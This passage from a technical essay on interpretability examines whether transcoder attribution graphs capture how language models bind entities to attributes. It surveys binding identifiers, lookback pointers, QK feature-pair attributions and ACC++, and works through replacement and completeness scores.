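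No node explains the reversal. The city features are identical in both runs because they come before the final name, and in this kind of transformer later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Only the final name changed, but it has no edge to either city feature and doesn't favour either city by itself.

Suppose "Rome" carries a tag linking it to Bob, "Paris" carries one linking it to Alice, and the last name in the prompt queries for its own tag. If a match gives an attention score of 2.2 and a mismatch gives 0, the exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. Changing the last name changes which city matches. In the toy model, the comparison that sets these scores binds Bob to Rome, but the graph does not represent it.

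As the defence of feature-based explanation predicted, the two graphs have the same city features with different connections. So they formally pass the role-swap check, but only because their edges record the result of the binding. Comparing them shows that the model can distinguish the two cases, which we already knew from its answers.

The first graph would also mislead anyone who used it to predict the effect of an intervention. Suppose we overwrite the last Bob with Alice inside the model. According to the graph, the edges stay at 4.5 and 0.5 and the answer remains "Rome", but the model would switch to "Paris". An experimenter who followed the usual procedure of keeping the attention weights from the original run would also get "Rome", so the experiment would appear to confirm the graph.

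This is an easy case of binding, because the model can answer correctly by copying whatever followed "Bob is in" the first time. It is essentially the Aunt Sally prompt with a second name added. Even so, the graph leaves out the step that selects the right answer.

### Whether token positions are enough

Every node in an attribution graph has a position, and a reader could use these positions to work out who is where in the example. Bob is the sixth token and Rome is the ninth, in the same sentence, while Paris is in another. The graph may therefore seem to contain the binding already.

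But here the reader supplies the missing step from their knowledge of English, just as they did with "Bob is loved by Alice". Word proximity can't replace that knowledge. In "Alice and Bob are in Paris and Rome respectively", Paris is the city closest to "Bob" in the sentence, but Bob is in Rome.

Feng and Steinhardt tested more directly whether a model relies on token positions. They altered the position information in LLaMA 30B to gradually swap the apparent positions of the two names in a passage. If the model paired people with countries by position, its answers should have switched by the end of the swap, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries had a small effect, which Feng and Steinhardt attributed to a general bias towards later items, whoever they belong to.

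A node's position can also mislead readers about which entity its feature describes. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 lists of eight characters and trained simple classifiers to read each character's trait from the model's activity. On the sentences about one character, classifiers could also read the previous character's trait. The model stored the two traits in largely separate directions, and the weights of their classifiers correlated at only 0.11. If Alice is described just before Bob, a tallness feature active in the middle of Bob's description may therefore be about Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that the usual practice of labelling features by the text where they are most active could get such features wrong.

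In a simple list, though, the position where the model uses a trait to find a name is usually a good guide to the trait's owner. When the model had to name the tall character, it relied on the words about that character. Replacing its activity on the next character's words had no effect, although the trait was readable there too.

For questions about how two characters are related, such as who came after Alice, the model did use the information about Alice stored on Bob's words. Altering the keys there had a larger effect than altering the values, the vectors that attention moves. This suggests that the information matters mainly in the matching step, which a graph with fixed attention patterns omits.

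Ordinary graphs are more likely to capture another relation, whether neighbouring characters have opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey asked a model whether any did, and found evidence that its MLP layers compare the traits. When Bob was cool, adding a direction for "the previous character is uncool" to the MLP input made the model more likely to report a conflict, but making the same change in the keys and values did not. Since transcoders replace MLPs in these graphs, a graph might well contain a feature that responds to the conflict, with arrows from both traits.

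Positions are least helpful when two pairs share a token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the word "food" goes with both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes". Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on questions about such sentences, and several much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded. Nearly all the models did well when each fact had its own sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the successful models do it. The models might store both pairs on "food", or avoid the overlap by storing one on the next token. If they store both on "food", we can't tell from a node's position which person goes with which verb.

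### Identifiers that mark pairs

If positions don't do the binding, something in the model's activity must. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds an identifier to each item, and that items which belong together get matching identifiers. For an entity e and an attribute a in pair number k, the activity on their words is

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).

The f terms represent the content, such as Alice or France, and the b terms identify the pair it belongs to. The model retrieves the city Alice lives in by selecting the attribute whose b term matches hers.

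Under these equations, averaging over 500 samples cancels the content and leaves an estimate of the difference between the first and second identifiers. Feng and Steinhardt used this estimate for the swap described earlier. They added it to the first country and subtracted it from the second, which should swap their identifiers, and did the same for the names. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

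| Question about | No change | Countries' identifiers swapped | Names' identifiers swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Swapping either set alone made the model give the other person's answer almost every time, and swapping both restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is very strong evidence by the standard of the fourth check.

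A complete graph of this mechanism would need nodes for both the identifier and the content at each word. It would also have to show that two identifiers match and that this match directs attention to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt speculate that attention heads make the comparison, but they didn't trace it. Even a graph that included the matching step might lack nodes for the identifiers. If attention heads write the identifiers and later heads read them, no MLP needs to process them, so a transcoder may have no features for them.

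It would help if the identifiers were the same from prompt to prompt, but Wattenberg and Viégas worried that they might be effectively random. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a task with three people and three countries, replacing its identifiers with estimates from the same task or from others. Accuracy was 0.88 with estimates from the same task and 0.87 with estimates from a task that lists all the entities before any attributes. It was 0.80 with estimates from a task about fruits, 0.71 with coloured shapes and 0.47 with short biographies. Chance accuracy was 0.33. Many of the identifiers are therefore reusable, and a dictionary could in principle learn features for "first pair" and "second pair".

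However, mixtures of identifiers often work as identifiers too, and the model confuses nearby ones. The identifiers look more like points in a continuous space than separate items, so a dictionary of discrete features may describe them poorly. Feng and Steinhardt also describe one question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism to bind entities and attributes.

### Pointers and addresses

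*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching step in more detail. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. Most of the published detail concerns Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 80 stories about which it answered correctly.

The mechanism is called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a reference, here an ordering identifier that marks an item as the first or second of its kind. One copy, the address, is stored beside information the model may need later, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is stored where the model will have to answer the question. The pointer forms a query and the address forms a key, and when they match, attention retrieves the payload.

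The model finds the drink in two lookups. It first uses the character and the container in the question to find the right drink's ordering identifier, such as "second drink". It then uses that identifier as a pointer to fetch the drink itself.

To separate the two stages, Prakash and colleagues replaced the model's activity at the last token with its activity from another story. In the original story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. In the other story, the right answer was tea, the first drink. Replacing the activity at layer 56 or later made the model answer "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the same replacement made it answer "beer". Neither story has beer as its answer, so the replacement activity must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

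An attribution graph for the original story would show coffee contributing to the output. It could also show attention moving an ordering identifier to the last token. But that identifier affects the answer by determining where later heads attend, and the graph would not trace that effect, so pruning would probably delete the identifier. A complete graph would have to include both lookbacks and show that the payload of the first serves as the pointer of the second.

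Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, found a similar pattern on a task where the pairs change. The prompt puts a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swaps the contents, and ends with a question about what is in Box R. Their experiments suggest that the model leaves the original pairs in place, rather than updating its record of every box, and redirects the search when it reaches the question. It looks up Box R, treats it as Box S and fetches the sock from where the text first mentions it.

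In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to do the task with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the whole model and 0.34 for random sets of heads. These heads work in stages, and the links between stages alternate between passing on information that the next heads move through their OV circuits and changing the next heads' queries. The last link before the answer changes queries. A graph with constant attention would leave out that link, which would cut the whole chain off from the output and leave only the final movement of the sock.

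Oh and Demberg also changed attention by itself, which is impossible in a graph that freezes attention patterns. They took one group of heads' attention patterns from a prompt where the model had to attend to a different place, and inserted them into the original run. The objects stayed the same, but the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. As a control, they inserted patterns from a prompt where the objects differed but the model had to attend to the same place. The score for the new object rose by only 0.26. The attention patterns therefore carry information about where to attend and almost none about which object is there.

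In the Gemma models, binding information showed up clearly in both queries and keys, but in the Llama models it was mostly in the keys. A method that detected only changes in the query would therefore work better on the Gemma models.

### More than one route to the same item

Even a graph with pointers and addresses might leave out some of the ways models retrieve an item. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes three and uses an experiment to tell them apart. One text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. Another text lists Ann second, says she loves pie, and asks what she loves. The researchers copy the activations at the last token of the second text into the first and see how the answer changes.

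- A positional mechanism looks for the second pair and gives "jam".
- A lexical mechanism looks for whatever goes with Ann and gives "ale".
- A reflexive mechanism has a pointer directly to "pie" and gives "pie".

A model that attends only backwards needs the third for some questions. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes first and can't receive any information about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a name that carries information about tea, and must first obtain a pointer to Tim.

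The researchers found this mixture in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end but explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where it tended to point to neighbouring items. A formula combining the three mechanisms matched Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only position, as an exact pointer, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every item the same probability.

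So a complete graph would need separate links for the three mechanisms, and the strengths of those links would change with the length of the list and the item being queried. An account of "Alice is in Paris. Bob is in Rome" might still work when the names change to Carol and Dave but fail for the tenth of twenty people. The check with new fillers should therefore vary the number of pairs as well as the names.

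A further difficulty arises when a text states several facts about the same person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that state, for instance, where each of several people was born and where they live now. They found that Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B represent each place with two coordinates, one for the person and one for the relation, which form a rough grid with a cell for each combination of person and relation.

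Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by asking questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" Sean lives in Perm, so the answer is the city where Jose lives. The model has to solve a small analogy by working out the relation in the first pair and applying it to the second. They chose this format partly because a direct question would let the model copy the answer by matching the wording. Shifting the relation coordinate in the example pair moved the model towards the answer for another relation. Disturbing the activity along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions made little difference.

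A single tag for Bob would therefore not explain the answer. The graph would have to show that the person and the relation come from different parts of the question and together select a cell. The middle layers carried the clearest signal, so a graph that went straight from a city's name to the output would leave that signal out.

There may also be no single node that holds the whole binding. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave models two objects, each with one colour in reality and another in a painting, and tried to read the colours from the activity on one object's word. The object's own colours were only slightly easier to read there than the other object's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This advantage had almost disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the models read the bound value again from its source when a question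 requires it, rather than keeping it in a lasting slot. If Bob's city works the same way, there may be no "Bob is in Rome" feature for a transcoder to find, and the binding would be visible only in how the question directs attention back to "Rome".

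## Explaining attention by pairs of features

A graph can explain how a question directs attention back to "Rome" only if it accounts for attention scores. Several groups have tried to add this step, and most start from the same algebra. A score is the product of a term from one position and a term from another, so if each term is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features.

### Splitting a score into pairs

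Let x be the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side) and y the residual stream at a position it could attend to (the key side). A head multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get the query and y by a matrix W_K to get the key. The score is therefore

s = (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) / √d = xᵀ W y, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d.

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in x when y stays the same, and linear in y when x stays the same. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of feature directions plus an error:

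x = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ + e_x

y = Σⱼ bⱼ dⱼ + e_y.

Multiplying these out gives

s = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + Σᵢ aᵢ (dᵢᵀ W e_y) + Σⱼ bⱼ (e_xᵀ W dⱼ) + e_xᵀ W e_y.

The first sum has one term for each pair of features. The other terms all involve an error on at least one side, so nobody can fully interpret them. Autoencoders usually also add a constant bias vector, which one can treat as a feature that is always active. The terms add up exactly to the score, but as with the local replacement model, this is not evidence for the features.

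The toy model given the prompt "Alice is in Paris. Bob is in Rome. Bob is in" shows how a pair of features could express "same person as the one asked about". Suppose the features "looking for a place" and "question about Bob" are both active at 2.0 at the last position. A "city" feature is active at 1.5 on both cities. "Belongs to Alice" is active at 1.1 on "Paris", and "belongs to Bob" is active at 1.1 on "Rome". Let dᵢᵀ W dⱼ be 1 for matching pairs and 0 for the rest.

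| Query feature | Key feature | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "looking for a place" | "city" | 2.0 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.0 | 2.0 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.0 |
| "question about Bob" | "belongs to Alice" | 2.0 × 1.1 × 0 = 0 | – |
| "question about Bob" | "belongs to Bob" | – | 2.0 × 1.1 × 1 = 2.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 5.2 |

The difference of 2.2 gives attention weights of about 0.1 and 0.9, as before. The largest terms come from "looking for a place" and "city", but they are the same for both cities, so the choice depends on the two Bob features instead. A list of pairs ranked by size can therefore put the pair that determines the choice below one that has no effect on it.

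This pair concerns only Bob. "Same person as the one asked about" is a pattern in W across many such pairs, where values are high if the two names match and low otherwise. The parallelogram constraint doesn't rule this pattern out, because it limits sums, while an attention score is computed by multiplication. The model also doesn't have to store each name separately. If it makes every "belongs to" direction by applying one matrix to the name's own direction, W only has to undo that matrix, and the match will work reasonably well even for names the head has never compared. A list of pairs for one prompt shows a single entry in this pattern.

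### QK attributions and head loadings

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic added this decomposition to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They call the terms QK attributions and list them by size for a given head and pair of positions, with a description of each feature.

To connect these lists to a graph, they also had to find out which heads were responsible for each arrow. This is difficult with transcoder features, because an arrow may span several layers and the number of possible routes grows exponentially. In a model with 20 heads per layer, there are 8,000 ways to pass through one head in each of three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing arrows only between neighbouring layers. The part of an arrow from feature s to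 feature t that goes through attention is then

Σₕ aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) · αₕ,

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, Oₕ Vₕ is the OV circuit of head h, and αₕ is its attention weight between the two positions. Each term in the sum is a head loading. A researcher can pick an arrow, find the heads with the largest loadings and look up which pairs of features made those heads attend where they did.

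However, these features no longer replace the MLPs, so effects that pass through an MLP are not linear. Kamath and colleagues warn that attributions through MLPs may be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Aunt Sally, opposites and bananas

Kamath and colleagues returned to several prompts that the earlier graphs had failed to explain. On the Aunt Sally prompt, they found the two steps expected of an induction mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. First, "first name" features on "Sally" match features on "Aunt" for a title before a name, and attention adds to "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

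To test this, they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys on "Sally" in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and output generic names for aunts instead. Since they changed only what the heads used for matching, this is good evidence that the features affect the answer through attention.

A feature for the names of aunts and uncles can't distinguish between two aunts. A variant of the prompt about Aunt Mary Sue is more informative. The model predicts "Sue" after the second "Aunt Mary", partly because "Mary" features match features for the token after "Mary". The aunt-and-uncle features also match each other, without interacting strongly with the "Mary" features. The "Mary" pair could in principle distinguish one aunt from another, though this prompt has only one.

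In the French version of the opposites prompt, a limited set of attention heads was responsible for the step from "small" to "large". Their attention scores depended on "opposite" features at the end of the prompt and "adjective" features on the word "petit". Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model give synonyms of "small", such as "faible", and suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect. This fills much of the gap that Lindsey and colleagues had marked with a dotted line. It wouldn't explain how a model handles the harder prompt that asks for the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "hot", because both words are adjectives and something else would have to direct the operation to the right one.

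The multiple-choice prompt does contain competing pairs. The heads that select the answer generally tend to attend to "correct answer" features, and this tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened these features on option B and in some runs added them to option A or C, and they report that the model's answers supported this account. The account explains how the model picks the marked option, but it explains less about how the model identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions. The experiment also did not swap the letters of two options, which would have tested the link between "B" and "1945".

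The most interesting result comes from a new prompt that asks whether the colour of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" if the prompt says red. In both cases, features on "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but they do so through different heads. The differences between the input features don't explain why the answers differ. Yellow and banana features together raise the scores of what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lower the scores of discordance heads, while red and banana features do the reverse. Replacing yellow with red on the query side of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the prompt.

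So two arrows between similar features can represent opposite relations, depending on which heads carry them. An ordinary attribution graph would hide this because it adds all the heads together. The prompt doesn't require binding, however, because the model can answer from an unordered list of "banana" and "yellow". The model would have to bind colours to fruits if the prompt first described a red banana and a yellow apple.

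Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one position's score doesn't fully explain attention, because attention to that position also depends on the scores of the others. They can inspect those other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also left the effect of word position on induction for later work. They list entity binding among the applications they would most like to pursue, so their case studies were not designed to test it.

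### Sparse units in place of attention heads

Kamath and colleagues kept the model's own attention heads, which are often hard to interpret because one head may do several unrelated things. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, builds complete replacement models that use low-rank sparse attention (LORSA) for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. Its *Llamascopium* page dates these models to February 2026.

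*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes LORSA, a design that gives each attention layer far more heads than it had originally, with only a few active at any token. Each new head writes in a single direction, so it can serve as a graph node much as a transcoder feature does. Deciding where to attend seems to need more than one dimension, so groups of heads share a larger QK circuit. Neuronpedia labels the version for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B "16k" and "k64", which indicates about 16,000 units with 64 active per token.

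Lin and colleagues redrew the Dallas graph with this method, using triangles for the attention units. Selecting a triangle shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, both individually and in pairs. This is an advance in what a public tool can display. But Lin and colleagues give no measurements in the announcement of how closely the replacement follows the original model, and the Dallas prompt contains only one city.

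The design also has a drawback for binding. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that units that each write in one direction will split a behaviour such as copying into many pieces. A head that copies whichever city it attends to might become one unit for Paris, another for Rome and so on, much as features split in transcoders.

### Searching for the match directly

Another approach does without a dictionary of features. Lee and colleagues look for the part of the query and key vectors that depends on whether some chosen property matches. For a property z, such as an item's place in a list, they compare keys that share the query's value of z with keys that don't:

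ΔC = E[q kᵀ | z matches] − E[q kᵀ | z differs].

If nothing else differs between the two groups, everything unrelated to z cancels out. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into pairs of directions. This shows how many dimensions the property occupies and which directions carry it in the queries and keys. On toy attention heads where the number of dimensions was known, the method found it correctly as long as the head had room to keep its properties separate.

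They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using prompts that put nine objects in nine lettered boxes and ask a question such as which box the jam is in. Nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. In these heads, the object's place in the list usually occupied two or three dimensions, and its identity usually occupied nine or ten. Both match mechanisms that earlier work on binding had proposed.

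Lee and colleagues then swapped only the order coordinates between the keys of the correct box and another box. This moved part of the head's attention to the other box. Swapping the identity coordinates too moved most of it, while swapping along random directions had a negligible effect. The experiment is close to Feng and Steinhardt's identifier swap, but it acts within the matching step itself. Lee and colleagues measured the shift in attention but not whether the model named the other box.

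A score is linear in the query, so they could also divide it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder. In their worked example, some of the score stays unexplained. The order part also adds somewhat to the score of one wrong box, and the identity part to that of another, which would not be visible in the final attention weights.

Researchers define what counts as a match, so the method can find only what fits their definition. The paper acknowledges that the model may categorize things differently.

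### Tracing what causes a head to attend

Attention-causal communication (ACC) requires neither a dictionary nor a chosen property. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use the head's own weights to find low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of the model write and the head reads. Singular value decomposition turns the score into

s = Σₖ σₖ (xᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀy),

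where each k is a channel with one direction on the query side, one on the key side and a strength σₖ. A head has only as many channels as its queries have dimensions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present an improved version called ACC++. It treats every combination of an earlier component and a channel as a possible signal, ranks these signals by their effect on the attention weight, and removes them one by one until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals become arrows, and the procedure repeats on the heads they came from. ACC++ uses the attention weight after the softmax, so it accounts for the competition between positions that QK attributions leave out.

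The traces are also much smaller, with the average trace for indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B shrinking from 688 nodes and 7,086 arrows to 87 nodes and 215 arrows. Franco and colleagues had one language model describe the signals and another judge whether each description fitted the contexts where the signal was strongest better than it fitted random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

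On the Dallas prompt, the ACC++ trace of Gemma 2 2B seems to differ from the usual graph. An MLP adds a signal to the final "is" that makes a head in layer 18 look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and brings back "Austin". The description of the trace mentions no Texas step, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so it could easily miss one. Transcoder graphs have the opposite weakness, and the two methods may work best together.

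### When a match is evidence of binding

In the toy example, the explanation relied on a feature on "Rome" that meant "belongs to Bob". Once the model has that feature, much of the binding has already happened, and the attention score only uses that binding. An explanation therefore has to both name the matching pair and show how "Rome" and the last position came to carry matching tags.

Researchers can sometimes trace this. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis, a tool for inspecting attention heads, on a text about a trip to Zambia. One of Haiku's heads attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", partly because "a" carried a Zambia feature. An earlier head had put the feature there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. If a graph could follow Bob's tag onto "Rome"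 in the same way, it would explain the binding as well as the lookup.

The same head shows a relation that holds across many fillers. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, though one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights turn a country's query away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. So a QK circuit can contain a general pattern of the kind the toy example needs. Here the model's weights store which city belongs to which country, so the prompt doesn't have to supply the pairs.

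ACC++ provides something close to the role-swap check. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". In GPT-2 Small, four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and another head writes the same signal on "to". A later head attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the signals match. When the answer is the first name, that later head receives quite different signals, with vaguer descriptions such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

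This mechanism is less general than the role-swap check requires. If GPT-2 Small represented giver and receiver as roles, swapping the names should have kept the same role signals and changed only which name had each one. Instead, the model seems to use one cue for the second name and others for the first. The prompt also describes only one gift, so a model could answer by choosing the name that occurs once.

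Contrastive covariance does better on the checks. Its prompts contain nine competing pairs, with the objects' order shuffled between prompts, and the order directions still worked for objects that Lee and colleagues hadn't used to find them. The intervention changed which key had which tag without replacing the box letters. The work doesn't explain how the tags got there or show that the model's answer changes with the attention.

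### Too many pairs and too many heads

If 100 features are active at each position, a head has 100 × 100 = 10,000 feature pairs for any two positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 combinations of a position with itself or an earlier one, so each head has 2.1 million terms. Kamath and colleagues describe their method as "somewhat brute force", and they keep it manageable by examining only the heads that carry important arrows.

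One shortcut is to sum each feature's terms over all the features it is paired with, which reduces the 10,000 numbers to 200. But the sum shows only that "question about Bob" mattered, and to explain binding we also need to know which feature it matched.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues suggest avoiding the quadratic growth by training separate features for queries and keys, and allowing each query feature to interact with only one key feature. Some versions compare whole vectors instead of single numbers. A feature comparing single numbers could represent "Bob matches Bob", whereas one comparing vectors might represent "same person" for every name at once. The researchers describe this as work in progress and ask readers to treat it like an informal talk.

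A single head may also be the wrong unit of analysis. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders for attention whose features could draw on any mixture of heads in a layer, and compared them with a version that limited each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features looked worse. The researchers took this as moderate evidence that the model spreads attention features over several heads. HeadVis, a later paper, is more cautious and reports no confirmed example of this in a real language model.

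The interventions point to a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads at once on the Aunt Sally prompt, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the others. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If ten heads each push the answer slightly toward "Rome", no single head's list of feature pairs will fully explain the answer, and a researcher who tests one head at a time may wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

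### Labels for signals without content

An identifier that marks Bob and Rome in one prompt might mark jam and Box Z in the next. Researchers usually label a feature by what its strongest examples have in common, but an identifier's examples could look unrelated even though the model uses it the same way each time.

Some binding signals seem to have a describable meaning because they record order. For example, "second item in a parallel pair" is a good label even though it contains no name. Lee and colleagues found similar order directions, and Prakash and colleagues describe similar ordering identifiers. A label such as "second pair" doesn't reveal on its own that Bob lives in Rome, but it is enough if the graph shows that Bob and Rome both carry it and that nobody else does.

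Even then, the general meaning may belong to the head more than to any feature. Luger and colleagues studied the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that it also works on sentiment classification and on dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head matches features that mark content as relevant with features for being about to produce that content. These features differ from task to task and are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map the ones that mark relevance close together. Someone who labelled each pair separately would get "correct answer" on one prompt and something about sentiment on another, and could miss that the head treats them alike. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has a single function but don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

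Plausible labels can also be wrong in their details. One early head attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1, and its feature pairs suggest that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Similarly, a pair labelled "same person" from a few two-person prompts might fail on the seventh person in a list.

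Truly arbitrary identifiers would be even harder. The automatic test that Franco and colleagues used would probably reject them, since no description would fit the contexts where they are strongest better than it fits random contexts. So the 69% of Gemma signals that failed may include some that are important for binding, along with plenty of noise. An experimenter can tell these apart without a label by swapping the signal between two items and checking whether the model now answers with the other item.

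## What error nodes and other gaps leave open

Even a graph that explained every attention score would leave out part of the model's computation, because transcoder features only approximate the MLP outputs. Error nodes make up the difference, but the graph can't explain them. If the model uses this unexplained activity to track which city is Bob's and which is Alice's, examining the features won't reveal the binding.

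### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph relies on errors. Both start from the influence calculation used for pruning, which rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. Only input tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so every path traced backwards from the output ends at one or the other. The replacement score is the share of influence that ends at tokens:

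R = Σₑ I(e),

where I(e) is the influence of token e on the output. Errors account for the remaining 1 − R.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. If ε(t) is the share of node t's input that comes directly from errors, then

C = Σₜ I(t) · (1 − ε(t)) / Σₜ I(t).

The sum runs over features and outputs. If the graph has a single output, that node counts with an influence of 1.

Consider a small graph with two tokens, E1 and E2, and two features, F1 and F2.

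| Node | Input from tokens | Input from features | Input from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.7 from E1 | – | 0.3 |
| F2 | 0.2 from E2 | 0.6 from F1 | 0.2 |
| Output | – | 0.8 from F2, 0.1 from F1 | 0.1 |

F2 has an influence of 0.8 on the output. F1 has 0.1 directly and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through F2, for a total of 0.58. The tokens therefore have

I(E1) = 0.58 × 0.7 = 0.406

I(E2) = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16,

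which gives a replacement score of 0.566. The completeness score is

C = (1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.58 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.58) = 0.82.

No node gets more than 30% of its input from error nodes, yet 43% of the influence on the output starts at one. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because influence can't be traced back past an error node at any step. If every node in a chain got 20% of its input from error nodes, the completeness score would be 0.8 for a chain of any length, but the replacement score would fall from 0.8 after one step to 0.64 after two and 0.33 after five.

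In other research on circuits, "completeness" means that a circuit contains all the important paths to the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) tests for this by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how well the rest performs the task. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit must be missing a path to the answer. A graph's completeness score involves no such test, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean the graph contains 95% of the important paths.

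### What the measured figures refer to

The reconstruction errors given earlier, 11.5% for 18L's largest transcoder and 21.7% for Haiku's, measure how far the predicted MLP outputs are from the true ones, averaged across layers. They aren't percentages of wrong answers or of unexplained influence. An error's effect on the answer also depends on whether later parts of the model are sensitive to its direction, so a small error can change the answer and a large one can leave it unchanged.

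Ameisen and colleagues give an example of graph scores from 18L, apparently for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone".

| Transcoders, 10 million features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are almost equally complete at each step, so most of the difference in their replacement scores probably comes from path length. If every step kept the same share of its input, a replacement score of 0.61 would correspond to about 2.2 steps in the cross-layer graph, and 0.37 to about four steps in the per-layer graph. These are close to the average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 for the Copenhagen prompt described earlier. Since training encourages cross-layer transcoders to merge steps that the original model may take separately, a higher replacement score doesn't necessarily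 mean a better explanation.

Reconstruction error also predicts these scores poorly. The transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain roughly 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, so they leave at least about as much unexplained as Haiku's transcoder does. Yet the graphs built with them have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ.

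Pruning lowers the scores further, because Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. They chose not to score the published diagrams, which show even less than the pruned graphs, because these diagrams often leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem.

Neuronpedia scores the smaller graphs that users assemble. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* explains that Neuronpedia's version of the replacement score counts only the influence that flows from tokens to the output through features the user has grouped. This score is closer to what a reader of the diagram sees.

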